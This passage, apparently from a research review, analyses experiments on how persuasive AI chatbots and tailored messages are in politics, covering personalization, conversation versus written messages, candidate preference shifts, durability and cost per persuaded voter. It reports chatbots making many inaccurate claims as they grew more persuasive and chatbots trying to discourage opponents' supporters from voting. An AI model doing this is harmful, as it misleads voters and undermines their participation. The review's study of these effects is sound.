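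Giving GPT-4 more data about each person didn't clearly help either. Each additional trait in its instructions was associated with a gain of 0.13 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.20), and messages based on nine traits did about as well as messages based on one. No single trait was more useful than the others. People aged 46 or older responded better to tailored messages than younger people did, but the researchers checked several such groups, so one significant result isn't strong evidence.

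Part of the published exchange with Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz was about how much GPT-4 had tailored the messages. Teeny and Matz argued that it hadn't tailored them enough. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that the personalization was slight, citing their own check. In it, people who read a correctly tailored message were only about 4 percentage points more likely than other readers to say that it would persuade someone somewhat similar to them.

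The two sides still disagreed about what to expect from demographic data, which Teeny and Matz considered too simple. Hackenburg and Margetts also noted that several of the studies cited against them did not measure attitude change in a randomized experiment. Both sides have a point, because they tested different things. Teeny and Matz's own studies used rich psychological data, but mostly compared matched with mismatched messages and relied heavily on ratings. Hackenburg and Margetts measured opinions and used a stronger comparison, but had only the kind of data in voter files and surveys.

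### Smaller gains that these experiments could miss

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports two more experiments with GPT-4, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on school education with 1,819. In each, one group read a generic message and another read messages that GPT-4 had tailored to each person's answers about age, religion, income, party, ideology and other characteristics. Both kinds of message moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, with no clear difference between them.

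The researchers also compared the texts using software and found that the tailored and generic messages differed in presentation but made largely the same main arguments. GPT-4 may therefore have changed how it addressed people without finding a reason that mattered more to them. Its instructions were not to mention the reader's characteristics, which might have encouraged this.

The experiments could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 percentage points or more. If a generic message moves people by 3 points, tailoring would have to make it about 50% more persuasive to produce a difference that large. A 10% gain, or 0.3 points, would be very hard to detect.

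*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* had enough participants, 76,977 across three experiments in Britain, to measure a much smaller gain. The researchers personalized chatbots in three ways:

1. They put the participant's starting opinion, and the participant's own explanation of it, into the chatbot's instructions.
2. They trained models on earlier conversations together with these data and nine demographic and political details.
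3. They trained a second model to use the same data to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive, and the chatbot sent that reply.

Averaged over all three methods, personalization increased the effect of a conversation by 0.43 percentage points (pp), with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.64. Without it, the effect was 8.5 pp, so personalization made the chatbots about 5% more persuasive. No method in any of the experiments added more than 1 pp.

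This is the most precise estimate available for tailoring by AI, and it is clearly above zero. It may understate what the same data would add to a leaflet, because a chatbot without personal data can still learn what someone thinks during the conversation, which a leaflet can't do. But people's explanations of their opinions in their own words are better material than most campaigns have, and even those added little.

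The null results for GPT-4's written messages don't contradict this estimate. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, a 5% gain over the generic message would have been about 0.3 percentage points, roughly a quarter of the standard error on that comparison. Neither that experiment nor *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* could have detected an effect that small.

### Debates with and without personal data

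*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* has a much larger main result. Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another participant or GPT-4 for about ten minutes, on a topic and side that the researchers assigned. In half the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, it raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2% (interval 26.0% to 160.7%).

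That figure compares GPT-4 that had personal data with humans who didn't, so it mixes the effect of tailoring with the effect of debating an AI. GPT-4 without the data also did somewhat better than humans, by 21.9%, although this could be due to chance. The fairer comparison is between the two versions of GPT-4:

1.812 ÷ 1.219 ≈ 1.49

Personal data therefore raised the odds by about 49%, which was just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Only about 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, so the confidence interval implied by that p-value is wide, from roughly 2% to 117%, and the true gain could be very small or large. On topics where people held the strongest opinions, even the difference between personalized GPT-4 and ordinary humans wasn't statistically significant.

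The setting also differed from a campaign because participants had to argue for an assigned side. In every condition except the one with personalized GPT-4, they tended to move further toward that side by the end. GPT-4's advantage may come partly from keeping people from talking themselves into a position, something voters don't do when they read a leaflet. Humans who could see their opponent's details did no better than humans who couldn't, and the point estimate was lower. If the gain from personalization is real, it depends on using the data in a way that ordinary people couldn't.

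Salvi and colleagues found little difference in style between GPT-4's arguments with and without the data. The data may instead have changed which arguments it chose. That would contrast with the written messages in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, where the presentation changed but the main arguments stayed much the same.

### Tailoring against the best of many ads

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, compared tailoring with the best of many tested ads. They did not ask an AI to guess what would appeal to each kind of person. MIT News describes their three-step procedure in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*.

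1. Test the ads. In 2022 they recruited over 23,000 people online and showed most of them one of many video ads about either the US Citizenship Act of 2021, an immigration bill, or universal basic income. A control group saw only basic information about the policy.
2. Model the responses. They trained a machine learning model on the results to predict which ad would work best on which kind of person, using between one and four personal characteristics.
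3. Assign the ads. They recruited over 5,000 more people and randomly divided them into groups. One saw the ad that the model chose for each person, another saw the ad that had done best overall, and a third saw an ad chosen at random. A control group again saw no ad.

Using new participants in the third step made the comparison fair. Measuring the gain on the people who supplied the data would have overstated it by counting ads that did well by luck.

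The tailored ads moved opinions about 70% more than the best single ad, though the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two policies. In a second experiment, the model instead selected which policy to discuss with each person, and the gain was smaller.

Tailoring on one characteristic, such as party, worked as well as tailoring on several. The other characteristics may not affect which ad works best, or the model may have had too little data to learn their effects. If there were 20 ads for each policy, about 575 people would have seen each ad. Dividing them by party into three groups leaves about 190 people per group, which is enough to learn something. Dividing them by four characteristics with three values each leaves about seven per group. A model can share information between similar groups, but it can't reliably estimate many small differences from so few people.

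A campaign can probably get most of the available gain from tailoring by using one fact it already has about each voter. Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that they "didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works" in the sense of targeting people by many characteristics. An AI that inferred dozens of hidden traits would have added nothing in this experiment unless one of those traits was more useful than the ones the researchers already had.

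For presidential ads like those Coppock and colleagues studied, a 70% gain would add only about half a point. A campaign would also have to pay for the first step. Jacobs-Harukawa used a similar procedure with five ads against Joe Biden, but compared it with choosing ads at random.

### Why AI tailoring adds so little

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) calls the findings on personalization conflicting, and *Sensed but Not Told* also cites studies on both sides. The findings conflict less once we separate studies that measure ratings from those that measure opinions, and comparisons with mismatched messages from comparisons with generic ones. These distinctions still don't explain why Tappin and colleagues found a large gain from tailoring on one issue, or why AI systems that had plenty of information about people gained very little from it.

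One possible explanation is that people mostly respond alike, because the strongest argument for a policy appeals to nearly everyone. Coppock and colleagues' results on presidential ads fit this. So does a study of climate messages described by the LSE Impact Blog (2025), which concludes that campaigns can change attitudes without emphasizing different things to different people. But similar responses can't be the whole explanation, because Tappin and colleagues' model could not have beaten the best single ad if everyone had responded alike.

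It also doesn't explain why GPT-4's tailored messages did worse than its generic ones on China and NATO. Tailoring seems to have made those messages worse, since the two kinds should have done about equally well if it had no effect. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that models represent the views of different groups poorly. They cite an evaluation of nine language models on 22 American demographic groups, in which no model accurately reproduced the groups' range of opinions. Training on human feedback may make this worse by pushing a model toward the most common view in each group. A message tailored to Democrats would then be written for a stereotypical Democrat, and many Democrats might find it off-putting.

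In the University of Oxford (2024) announcement of the study, Hackenburg said that either tailoring text is not a very effective strategy or GPT-4 couldn't do it well when used in this way. The contrast with Tappin and colleagues' results favors the second explanation, at least on some issues. Their model learned from thousands of responses which ad worked on whom, while GPT-4's tailoring relied on guesses that may be no better than those of campaign professionals.

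This comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies also covered different issues and one used video while the other used text. A direct test would have an AI write many messages, try them on a large sample, and use the results to match messages to people.

Teeny and Matz's explanation, that the data were too limited, has weaker support. Adding characteristics made no clear difference for Hackenburg and Margetts or for Tappin and colleagues, and participants' own explanations of their opinions gave chatbots only a small advantage. None of these studies used personality profiles, though. Matz and colleagues did, but in preliminary tests a fuller profile didn't help ChatGPT write a better ad. ChatGPT tended to add material for each trait in turn instead of combining them, so they gave it only each person's most distinctive trait. Richer data would help only if a model could use them,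 and current models may be better at this.

### Newer models and richer data

The political experiments on tailoring used language models that are now old. Hackenburg and Margetts expected stronger models or different methods to do better, and regarded their result as a lower bound. But a stronger model may also write a better generic message, so more persuasive models don't necessarily increase the gain from tailoring.

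In the largest recent comparison of leading models, Chen and colleagues tested seven, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, on 19,145 people. They varied the model and the general instructions for persuading, but did not randomly give some chatbots personal data and withhold it from others. Their results therefore don't show how much more persuasive newer chatbots would be if they knew more about each person.

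Experiments outside politics give some reason to expect more from tailoring. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI assistant that adapted its advice to the user's context changed people's decisions. It also raised their average rating of how influenced they felt from 4.46 to 5.20. Changing only the assistant's style had no detectable effect on how people saw it. If the same is true in politics, an AI would gain more from arguments that bear on a voter's circumstances than from a style that suits their personality, though some voters might notice the attempt to influence them.

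*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) studied 407 people in a fictional scenario where nobody had prior opinions or knowledge. Its results suggest that even an unpersonalized AI assistant is more likely than an expert to persuade people. It recommends that future experiments include an untailored assistant and measure decisions. *Tailored to you* (2026) tests personalization based on an assistant's memory and on survey answers. This is closer to the rich data Teeny has in mind, but the study concerns personal advice.

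Apparently nobody has yet published a political experiment that gives a leading 2026 model detailed psychological data or chat histories and compares its messages with the best single message. Such an experiment would need many participants, because if the gain is still around 5%, a study as large as Hackenburg and Margetts's would probably miss it. A campaign deciding whether to buy the data would also struggle to tell a gain that small from zero.

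## Whether conversation with a chatbot persuades more

Giving a chatbot personal data about someone makes it more persuasive by about half a percentage point (pp). Letting people talk with an AI system, instead of reading a message it wrote, adds seven or eight times as much, at least among people who are paid to take part. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* provides the best evidence. Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message written by a model, and others discussed an issue with the same model. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the message moved opinions by 6.1 pp and the conversation moved them by 2.9 pp more than that. With the later GPT-4.5, the message moved opinions by 6.9 pp and the conversation by 3.6 pp more. The paper reports that conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5, although the GPT-4o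 figures above give an advantage closer to 48%.

These are points on a 0-to-100 scale on which people rated their agreement with a policy. A 9-point rise doesn't mean that 9% of people changed sides, because someone who moves from 20 to 29 is still opposed.

For a campaign that already uses AI to write its messages, conversation adds 3 to 4 points among voters who take part. But the average conversation lasted nine minutes, while most people can read 200 words in about one. If Ortiz could hold a voter's attention for nine minutes, she could instead send several messages on different issues, an alternative the experiments didn't test.

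*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found no clear advantage for conversation, but it could easily have missed one even if conversation was about 50% more persuasive than its written messages. That would be a difference of 1.3 to 2 percentage points, close to the smallest it could reliably detect.

### Training, instructions and size

Companies first train a large language model on an enormous amount of text, then train it further to behave in particular ways, such as answering questions helpfully. This second stage is called post-training. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested two kinds of post-training meant to make models more persuasive.

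One method trained openly available models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment, which had no detectable effect. Another used about 56,000 conversations to train a separate model to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 percentage points (pp) to the 7.3 pp that the open models achieved without it, but only 0.6 pp to the 9.8 pp that the companies' own leading models achieved, possibly because those models' drafts were too similar for the choice between them to matter much.

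The companies' ordinary post-training made a larger difference. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 pp more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be the same size. The researchers predict that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 pp, and a hundred times as much would add 3.2 pp. A routine update can therefore make a chatbot considerably more persuasive, even when no one has announced a more powerful model.

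A campaign can change a model's instructions more easily than it can retrain the model. Models told to rely on facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques that work when people use them did worse than that basic instruction, including appeals to the listener's moral values and deep canvassing, in which the canvasser listens at length and exchanges personal stories.

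More persuasive chatbots also made more mistakes. Fact-checking software, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all the models' claims as accurate. Instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts raised the number of checkable claims per conversation from fewer than 10 to more than 25, but lowered the share that were accurate from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move opinions by 15.9 pp on average, and by 26.1 pp among people who initially disagreed, but that 30% of the claims would be inaccurate.

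When researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. It is more likely that models make false claims because they run out of good facts when told to produce dozens. These claims are still a serious drawback for a campaign, which can check a leaflet before printing it but can't check what a chatbot will say to each voter.

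### Conversations about candidates

Opinions on policies are usually easier to change than votes. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could change voters' preferences between candidates in three national elections. Participants rated their preference between the two main candidates from 0 to 100, chatted with a chatbot that argued for one of them, then rated their preference again. They also said how they would vote if the election were held that day.

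The main results compare people who talked with opposing chatbots. In the United States, people who talked with the pro-Trump chatbot ended up 2.9 points closer to Trump than those who talked with the pro-Harris one. This gap combines the effects of both chatbots, so if they were equally persuasive, each moved people by about 1.5 points compared with no conversation. The table shows the gaps in all three countries. The last column is the difference between the two groups in the percentage who said they would vote for each candidate.

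| Election | Gap in preference (0–100) | Gap in stated vote (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2.9 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | 10.0 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025, first round | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

The share of people who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 pp after a conversation with the pro-Harris chatbot, and Trump's share rose by 1.4 pp after a conversation with the pro-Trump chatbot. In Canada, the equivalent increases were 5.0 pp for Mark Carney and 7.2 pp for Pierre Poilievre. No group had a neutral conversation, so a few of these people might have changed their answers anyway.

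Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters* reports that one in 21 people who hadn't planned to vote for Harris said they would after talking with the pro-Harris chatbot. The figure for Trump was one in 35. These figures are larger than those above because they exclude people who already supported the candidate.

The chatbots were most persuasive with opponents. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her when the conversation was about policy, and describes this as about four times the effect of ads tested in 2016 and 2020. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from ads. The presidential ads that Coppock and colleagues tested moved voting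 intentions by 0.7 pp, so increases of 1.4 and 2.1 pp are two and three times as large. The comparison is rough because those ads had different audiences in different elections.

It isn't clear why the effects were so much larger in Canada and Poland. One possible reason is that few candidates have been as familiar to voters as Trump, so the chatbots had less to tell American voters. A smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics fits this explanation. Among its 501 participants, a chatbot moved strong opponents 14.8 points toward the measure and strong supporters 5.6 points away from it, both compared with a control group. Field experiments also found some of the largest effects on ballot measures.

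In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues also restricted what the chatbots could do. Barring them from using facts and evidence cut the gap in preference from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Barring them from personalizing their arguments, tested only in Poland, cut it from 9.9 to 8.4 points, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Chen, Kalla and Le object that a model forbidden to use facts may also argue worse in other ways, so the larger drops may exaggerate how much the facts contributed. Even so, the facts seem to have mattered more than the personalization.

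The American chatbots also encouraged their own candidate's supporters to vote and tried to discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting. Supporters' stated likelihood of voting rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, but the attempts to discourage opponents had no detectable effect.

### Chatbots against campaign ads

A chatbot gives campaigns an advantage only if it persuades people more than the ads they already have. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that it didn't. A chatbot running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed views on immigration about as much as a three-minute video of a teacher. A second experiment compared the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 30- to 60-second campaign ads on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The chatbot and the ads increased support by almost exactly the same amount, and the ads did slightly better on a more detailed five-point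 scale.

By August 2025 the result had changed. Chen, Kalla and Le tested how well four newer models could persuade people that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The chatbots raised the share of people in favor by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. All four models did better than the video.

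The paper also reports that chatbots arguing against a higher minimum wage had an effect of 13.6 pp, compared with 5.9 pp for an ad. But a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the ad, so the researchers moved these people into the control group and used the ad's effect from their 2025 study, which was 9.7 pp. They then reweighted the earlier participants to resemble the new ones, which lowered the estimate to 5.9 pp. They describe the differences between the two sets of participants as small, so it is surprising that adjusting for them reduced the ad's effect by two-fifths. Without the adjustment, the chatbots' advantage would be 3.9 pp instead of 7.7 pp.

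The claim that chatbots now persuade more than ads therefore relies mostly on one video about one issue. A second experiment in November 2025 tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 but didn't include any ads. These models were persuasive when arguing against people's existing views, whether they argued for the liberal or the conservative position. Their effects were larger when they argued for the liberal position on each issue, but that may be because conservatives and liberals differ in how easily they change their minds in a survey.

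Chen, Kalla and Le attribute the improvement since 2025 to more capable models, but the chatbots' instructions and the amount they wrote also changed. The earlier chatbots were told to listen, build rapport and use simple language, and typically wrote fewer than 300 words per conversation. The newer ones were either given no advice or told to use information, and typically wrote 614 words. Some of the improvement may come from dropping the rapport-building advice, since deep canvassing made chatbots less persuasive in the British experiments. The researchers didn't test an old model with the new instructions, which would have separated the two explanations.

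The instruction to use information, which had worked best in Britain, had mixed results here. The table shows the effects from the November experiment, in percentage points.

| Model | No advice | Told to use information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

Most of these differences are small compared with the standard errors of the estimates, which range from 2 to 5 pp. The drop for GPT-5 is more convincing because OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed a similar one in the August experiment, from 17.1 to 12.7 pp. Without advice, GPT-5 often urged people to take concrete action, such as calling a representative, and opinions changed more in conversations with more of these appeals. But a chatbot may make such appeals mainly to people it is already winning over. A campaign would need to test each combination of model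 and instructions, because the best instructions for one model may not suit another.

### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared recent models with people who typed their arguments to participants. The human persuaders included ordinary survey participants, the winners of a persuasion tournament, champion debaters and professional canvassers. All but the ordinary participants competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinions on British policies, compared with a neutral conversation.

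| Persuader | Effect (pp) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 |
| Champion debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | about 12.9 |

The unlimited AI wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The unlimited AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the limited version. Across the groups, more claims were associated with larger effects, whether or not the claims were true. Participants' sense that the other side had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate.

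It is still uncertain why more claims should persuade people better. Each claim might persuade a little, or a long list might look like a strong case. A longer list might also be more likely to include the argument a particular person finds convincing, which would help explain why personal data add so little.

These results probably understate how persuasive canvassers can be, because canvassers normally talk to people at the door and this experiment made them type. The results are more relevant to campaigns that text voters. Texts have to be short, so a chatbot sending them would resemble the limited AI more than the unlimited one. It would lose its advantage over a champion debater, but Ortiz's volunteers are probably closer to the ordinary people in the first row, and even the limited AI was about 5 pp more persuasive than those people.

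### Changing what people do

A new opinion helps a campaign only if it affects what someone does. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had chatbots ask British participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter a name and email address. Conversations averaging seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a neutral conversation. The experiments didn't include a written appeal or a human persuader, so they don't show how much of this increase a campaign could have achieved without a chatbot.

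In the experiment with canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

The approaches that changed opinions most differed from those that got the most signatures. Instructing the chatbot to give information about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition, but it had the smallest effect on signing of the eight approaches tested, at 16.2 percentage points. A chatbot that could choose freely among all the techniques had the largest, at 23.7 points. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found no correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing, but they compared only 15 combinations of model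 and instructions in one experiment and eight approaches in the other, so they could have missed a moderate correlation.

Further analysis suggested that chatbots mainly changed the opinions of people who didn't support the petition, and mainly got signatures from people who already did. Turnout campaigns also ask people who already agree with them to act, so a chatbot that is only average at changing minds might still be good at getting supporters to vote. However, signing the petition took a minute and participants did it right after the conversation, while a voter may have to remember for weeks and then travel to a polling place.

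### How much of the effect lasts

Several of these studies questioned people again later. The table shows how much of the immediate effect remained.

| Study | Persuader | Delay | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | GPT-4o | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues, United States | Chatbots for Harris and Trump | Over a month | 26–34% |
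| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 weeks | 57% |
| | Video of a teacher | 5 weeks | 56% |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | Recent models | 5–10 months | 14% |
| | Human persuaders | 5–10 months | 5% |

Lin and colleagues estimated in two ways how much of the effect lasted a month. The first method, which measured how well each person's immediate change in preference predicted that person's change a month later, gave 34%. The second compared the two groups directly a month later and gave 26%, but by then the difference between them was too small to distinguish from zero. The results for stated votes were also inconsistent, with the gap in support for Harris still about 3 pp and the gap for Trump gone. The paper's claim that about a third of the effect lasted is plausible, but it is much less certain than the immediate effect.

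Five weeks after the 2025 immigration experiment, the effects of the chatbot and the video had shrunk by almost the same proportion. If this holds for newer models, a chatbot that starts out 50% more persuasive than an ad will still be about 50% more persuasive a month later, but both effects will be much smaller. After a median of ten months, the effect of the AI that had beaten the debaters and canvassers fell from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

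These effects lasted longer than those of early campaign contact in the field experiments. One possible reason is that voters in a campaign hear replies from the other side. Participants who discussed a British policy with a chatbot may not have heard anything more about it for months.

### Why field experiments find much smaller effects

An effect of 12.9 pp is about a hundred times Kalla and Broockman's average of 0.13 pp for campaign contact shortly before a general election. Most of that difference has nothing to do with AI. Even the short video in the immigration experiment had nearly twenty times the effect of Coppock and colleagues' presidential ads, which were also tested in surveys. Much of the gap probably comes from asking about a policy that most people have rarely thought about rather than a presidential race.

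Lin and colleagues narrow this gap the most, because they asked about real candidates and voting intentions shortly before real elections. Their American effects of 1.4 to 2.1 pp are a better guide to a presidential campaign than any of the policy results. Ortiz might see a larger effect, since most of her district doesn't know her, but none of these experiments tested a little-known candidate for local office. The studies of petitions and donations also narrow the gap because they measured what people did, but no study here checked whether anyone voted.

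The later surveys partly address the problem of measuring effects immediately. They also make it less likely that participants were just telling researchers what they wanted to hear, since few people would keep that up for months. But most participants faced no campaign trying to change their minds back. Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that real political environments are full of contrasting messages and that people can ignore any source they choose.

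Paying people to take part may also exaggerate the effects. A *Nature* referee made this objection in the peer review file for Lin and colleagues' *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. People who agree to spend several minutes talking with a chatbot may be unusually open to new arguments. Participants did know that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), so the effects didn't depend on hiding its purpose.

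Comparisons within a single experiment are more useful to a campaign than the raw effects. If paid participants are unusually attentive and researchers question them immediately, the measured effects of the chatbot and the ad are both likely to be too large, but the ratio between them may still be roughly right. On current evidence, a conversation with a recent model is about one and a half times as persuasive as a short video or a written message. That ratio applies only to people who take part in the conversation or watch the ad, and an ad can reach people who would never answer a chatbot.

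None of these experiments shows how many voters would start a conversation. The closest evidence is from Britain, where participants in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* could stop after two exchanges and still be paid. They averaged seven, so people who have started talking about politics with a chatbot seem fairly willing to continue.

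## Whether voters engage with AI messages, and at what cost

When researchers and campaigns have invited people to talk with a political chatbot, only about one in a hundred has done so. Chen and colleagues bought ads in early 2025 inviting people to chat with an AI. From the results, they estimated that a campaign would pay $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded with a chatbot, and $100 for each voter it persuaded with ordinary ads.

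### How the estimate works

The calculation divides the cost of exposing one person to the message by the chance that this changes the person's mind:

cost per persuaded voter = cost per person exposed ÷ lasting effect on that person

Exposure means seeing an ad or having a conversation with a chatbot. In the researchers' first experiment on immigration, the video and the chatbot each still had an effect of about 5 percentage points (pp) five weeks later, so both calculations start from that figure.

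To allow for the extra attention people pay in a survey, Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the effect would remain if the video ran as a YouTube ad that viewers couldn't skip. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. The researchers used the lowest answer, because real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to be overconfident. That left an effect of 0.05 pp, or one person in 2,000. Practitioners said that a thousand views had cost about $50 in the 2024 election, so 2,000 views would have cost about $100.

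For the chatbot, the researchers tried three ways of finding people to talk to.

1. They spent $199.74 on Facebook and Instagram ads, which produced 55 conversations. Adding 5 cents per conversation for running the model gives $3.68 each.
2. They ran similar ads offering people $1 to take part. The ads and gift cards cost $264.35 and produced 102 conversations, at $2.64 each.
3. They priced conversations on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, at $2.39 each.

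They then assumed that each conversation would have the full 5 pp effect, so it would take 20 conversations to persuade one person.

| Method | Cost per person exposed | Assumed lasting effect (pp) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid, through Meta's ads | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, paid, through Meta's ads | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

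Almost all the money for the unpaid conversations was spent on finding people. If the AI model had been free, the cost per persuaded voter would have fallen from $74 to $73. Cheaper AI would therefore save little for a campaign that has to pay to reach voters.

### The assumption behind the chatbots' advantage

Chen and colleagues assumed that 1% of the ad's survey effect would carry over to the real world, but that 100% of the chatbot's would. The next table shows the cost per persuaded voter if the same share of the survey effect carries over for both.

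| Share of the survey effect that remains | Ad | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $4,780–7,360 |
| 14% | $7 | $340–530 |
| 60% | $1.70 | $80–120 |
| 100% | $1 | $48–74 |

The published comparison takes the ad's cost from the first row and the chatbot's from the last. When both costs come from the same row, the ad is far cheaper. The chatbot would match the ad's cost only if the share of its effect that it kept were 48 to 74 times as large as the ad's.

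The chatbot would probably keep a larger share. An ad can play while someone looks away from the screen, but a person who types replies must be paying some attention. Still, Chen and colleagues acknowledge they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, because the conversations on Prolific suggested that users there were more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than people who came through Meta's ads. Erring in the chatbot's favor makes sense in a study of how dangerous chatbots might be, but it misleads a campaign deciding what to buy.

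A persuaded voter in this model is also someone who changed their mind about college tuition for undocumented immigrants, which is easier than changing a vote. Even so, $100 per vote is believable for ads, because Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate for television of about six net votes per $1,000, or about $170 each. The chatbot figure looks too low. In the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, chatbots raised stated support for a candidate by 1.4 to 2.1 pp, and about a third of the effect on preferences seemed to last a month. If the lasting effect were 0.5 pp, a tenth of what Chen and colleagues assumed, each vote would cost ten times as much, about $480 to $740.

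Models have improved since then. If a chatbot is now 50% more persuasive than a video, as Chen and colleagues found in their later tuition experiment, the cost falls by a third, to between $320 and $490, which is still more than the estimates for ads.

### Why chatbots are harder to scale

YouTube estimated that a month of ads could reach 42 million people, who would not have to agree to take part. Chen and colleagues calculated that persuading one viewer in 2,000 would gain 21,000 votes. A chatbot can persuade only people who agree to talk to it. Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that paid all of them to chat would gain about 5,500 votes. A chatbot would be even less useful in a local race. If Prolific's users are spread evenly across the country, about 25 of them live among the 60,000 voters in Ortiz's district.

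Meta's platforms have a much larger audience, but few people responded. Of the 8,253 users who saw the ad offering payment, 73 (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. If 130 million Americans saw the ad and responded at the same rate, it would lead to about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters.

That total is larger than the one for YouTube, which is odd because the paper concludes that ads are easier to scale. The two methods have almost the same average effect per person who sees the ad. A 0.9% chance of a conversation with an effect of 5 pp averages out to 0.044 pp, compared with 0.05 pp for the video.

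But the total for Meta is much less reliable, because it comes from multiplying 73 conversations by about 16,000. Chen and colleagues think the total may be an upper bound, since a university ran the ads and people respond more readily to universities than to other organizations. Meta's software also looks for the users most likely to respond, so a larger campaign would probably pay more for each additional conversation.

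### The Wisconsin Supreme Court race

A campaign can avoid buying ads by texting voters directly. *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election*, a 2026 report by Wisconsin Public Radio, describes how a group called Defend Our Courts texted voters before the state's April election. The group wanted the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, to win. It worked with Convos, a startup that sells AI texting, to contact voters it had identified as undecided. One message described the sender as a "virtual assistant standing by to answer your questions" about Taylor's record.

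Defend Our Courts told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received texts and more than 10,000 responded, a rate of about 0.9%. The number of texts is higher if anyone received more than one. The response count probably overstates the number of real conversations, because it would include people who replied only to ask for the messages to stop. The report doesn't give the cost of the texting.

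About 99% of the people texted didn't reply, though this race should have suited a chatbot. According to the group's cofounder, most residents still didn't know whom they would vote for less than two months before the election, so many had something to learn. Taylor won easily, but without a control group it's impossible to tell whether the texts helped.

### Vendors' response rates

NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* reports higher figures, with about 5–10% of people responding and 10–20% of those exchanging ten or more texts. These figures appear alongside comments from Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another AI texting company. Santalucia also said that his company had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts.

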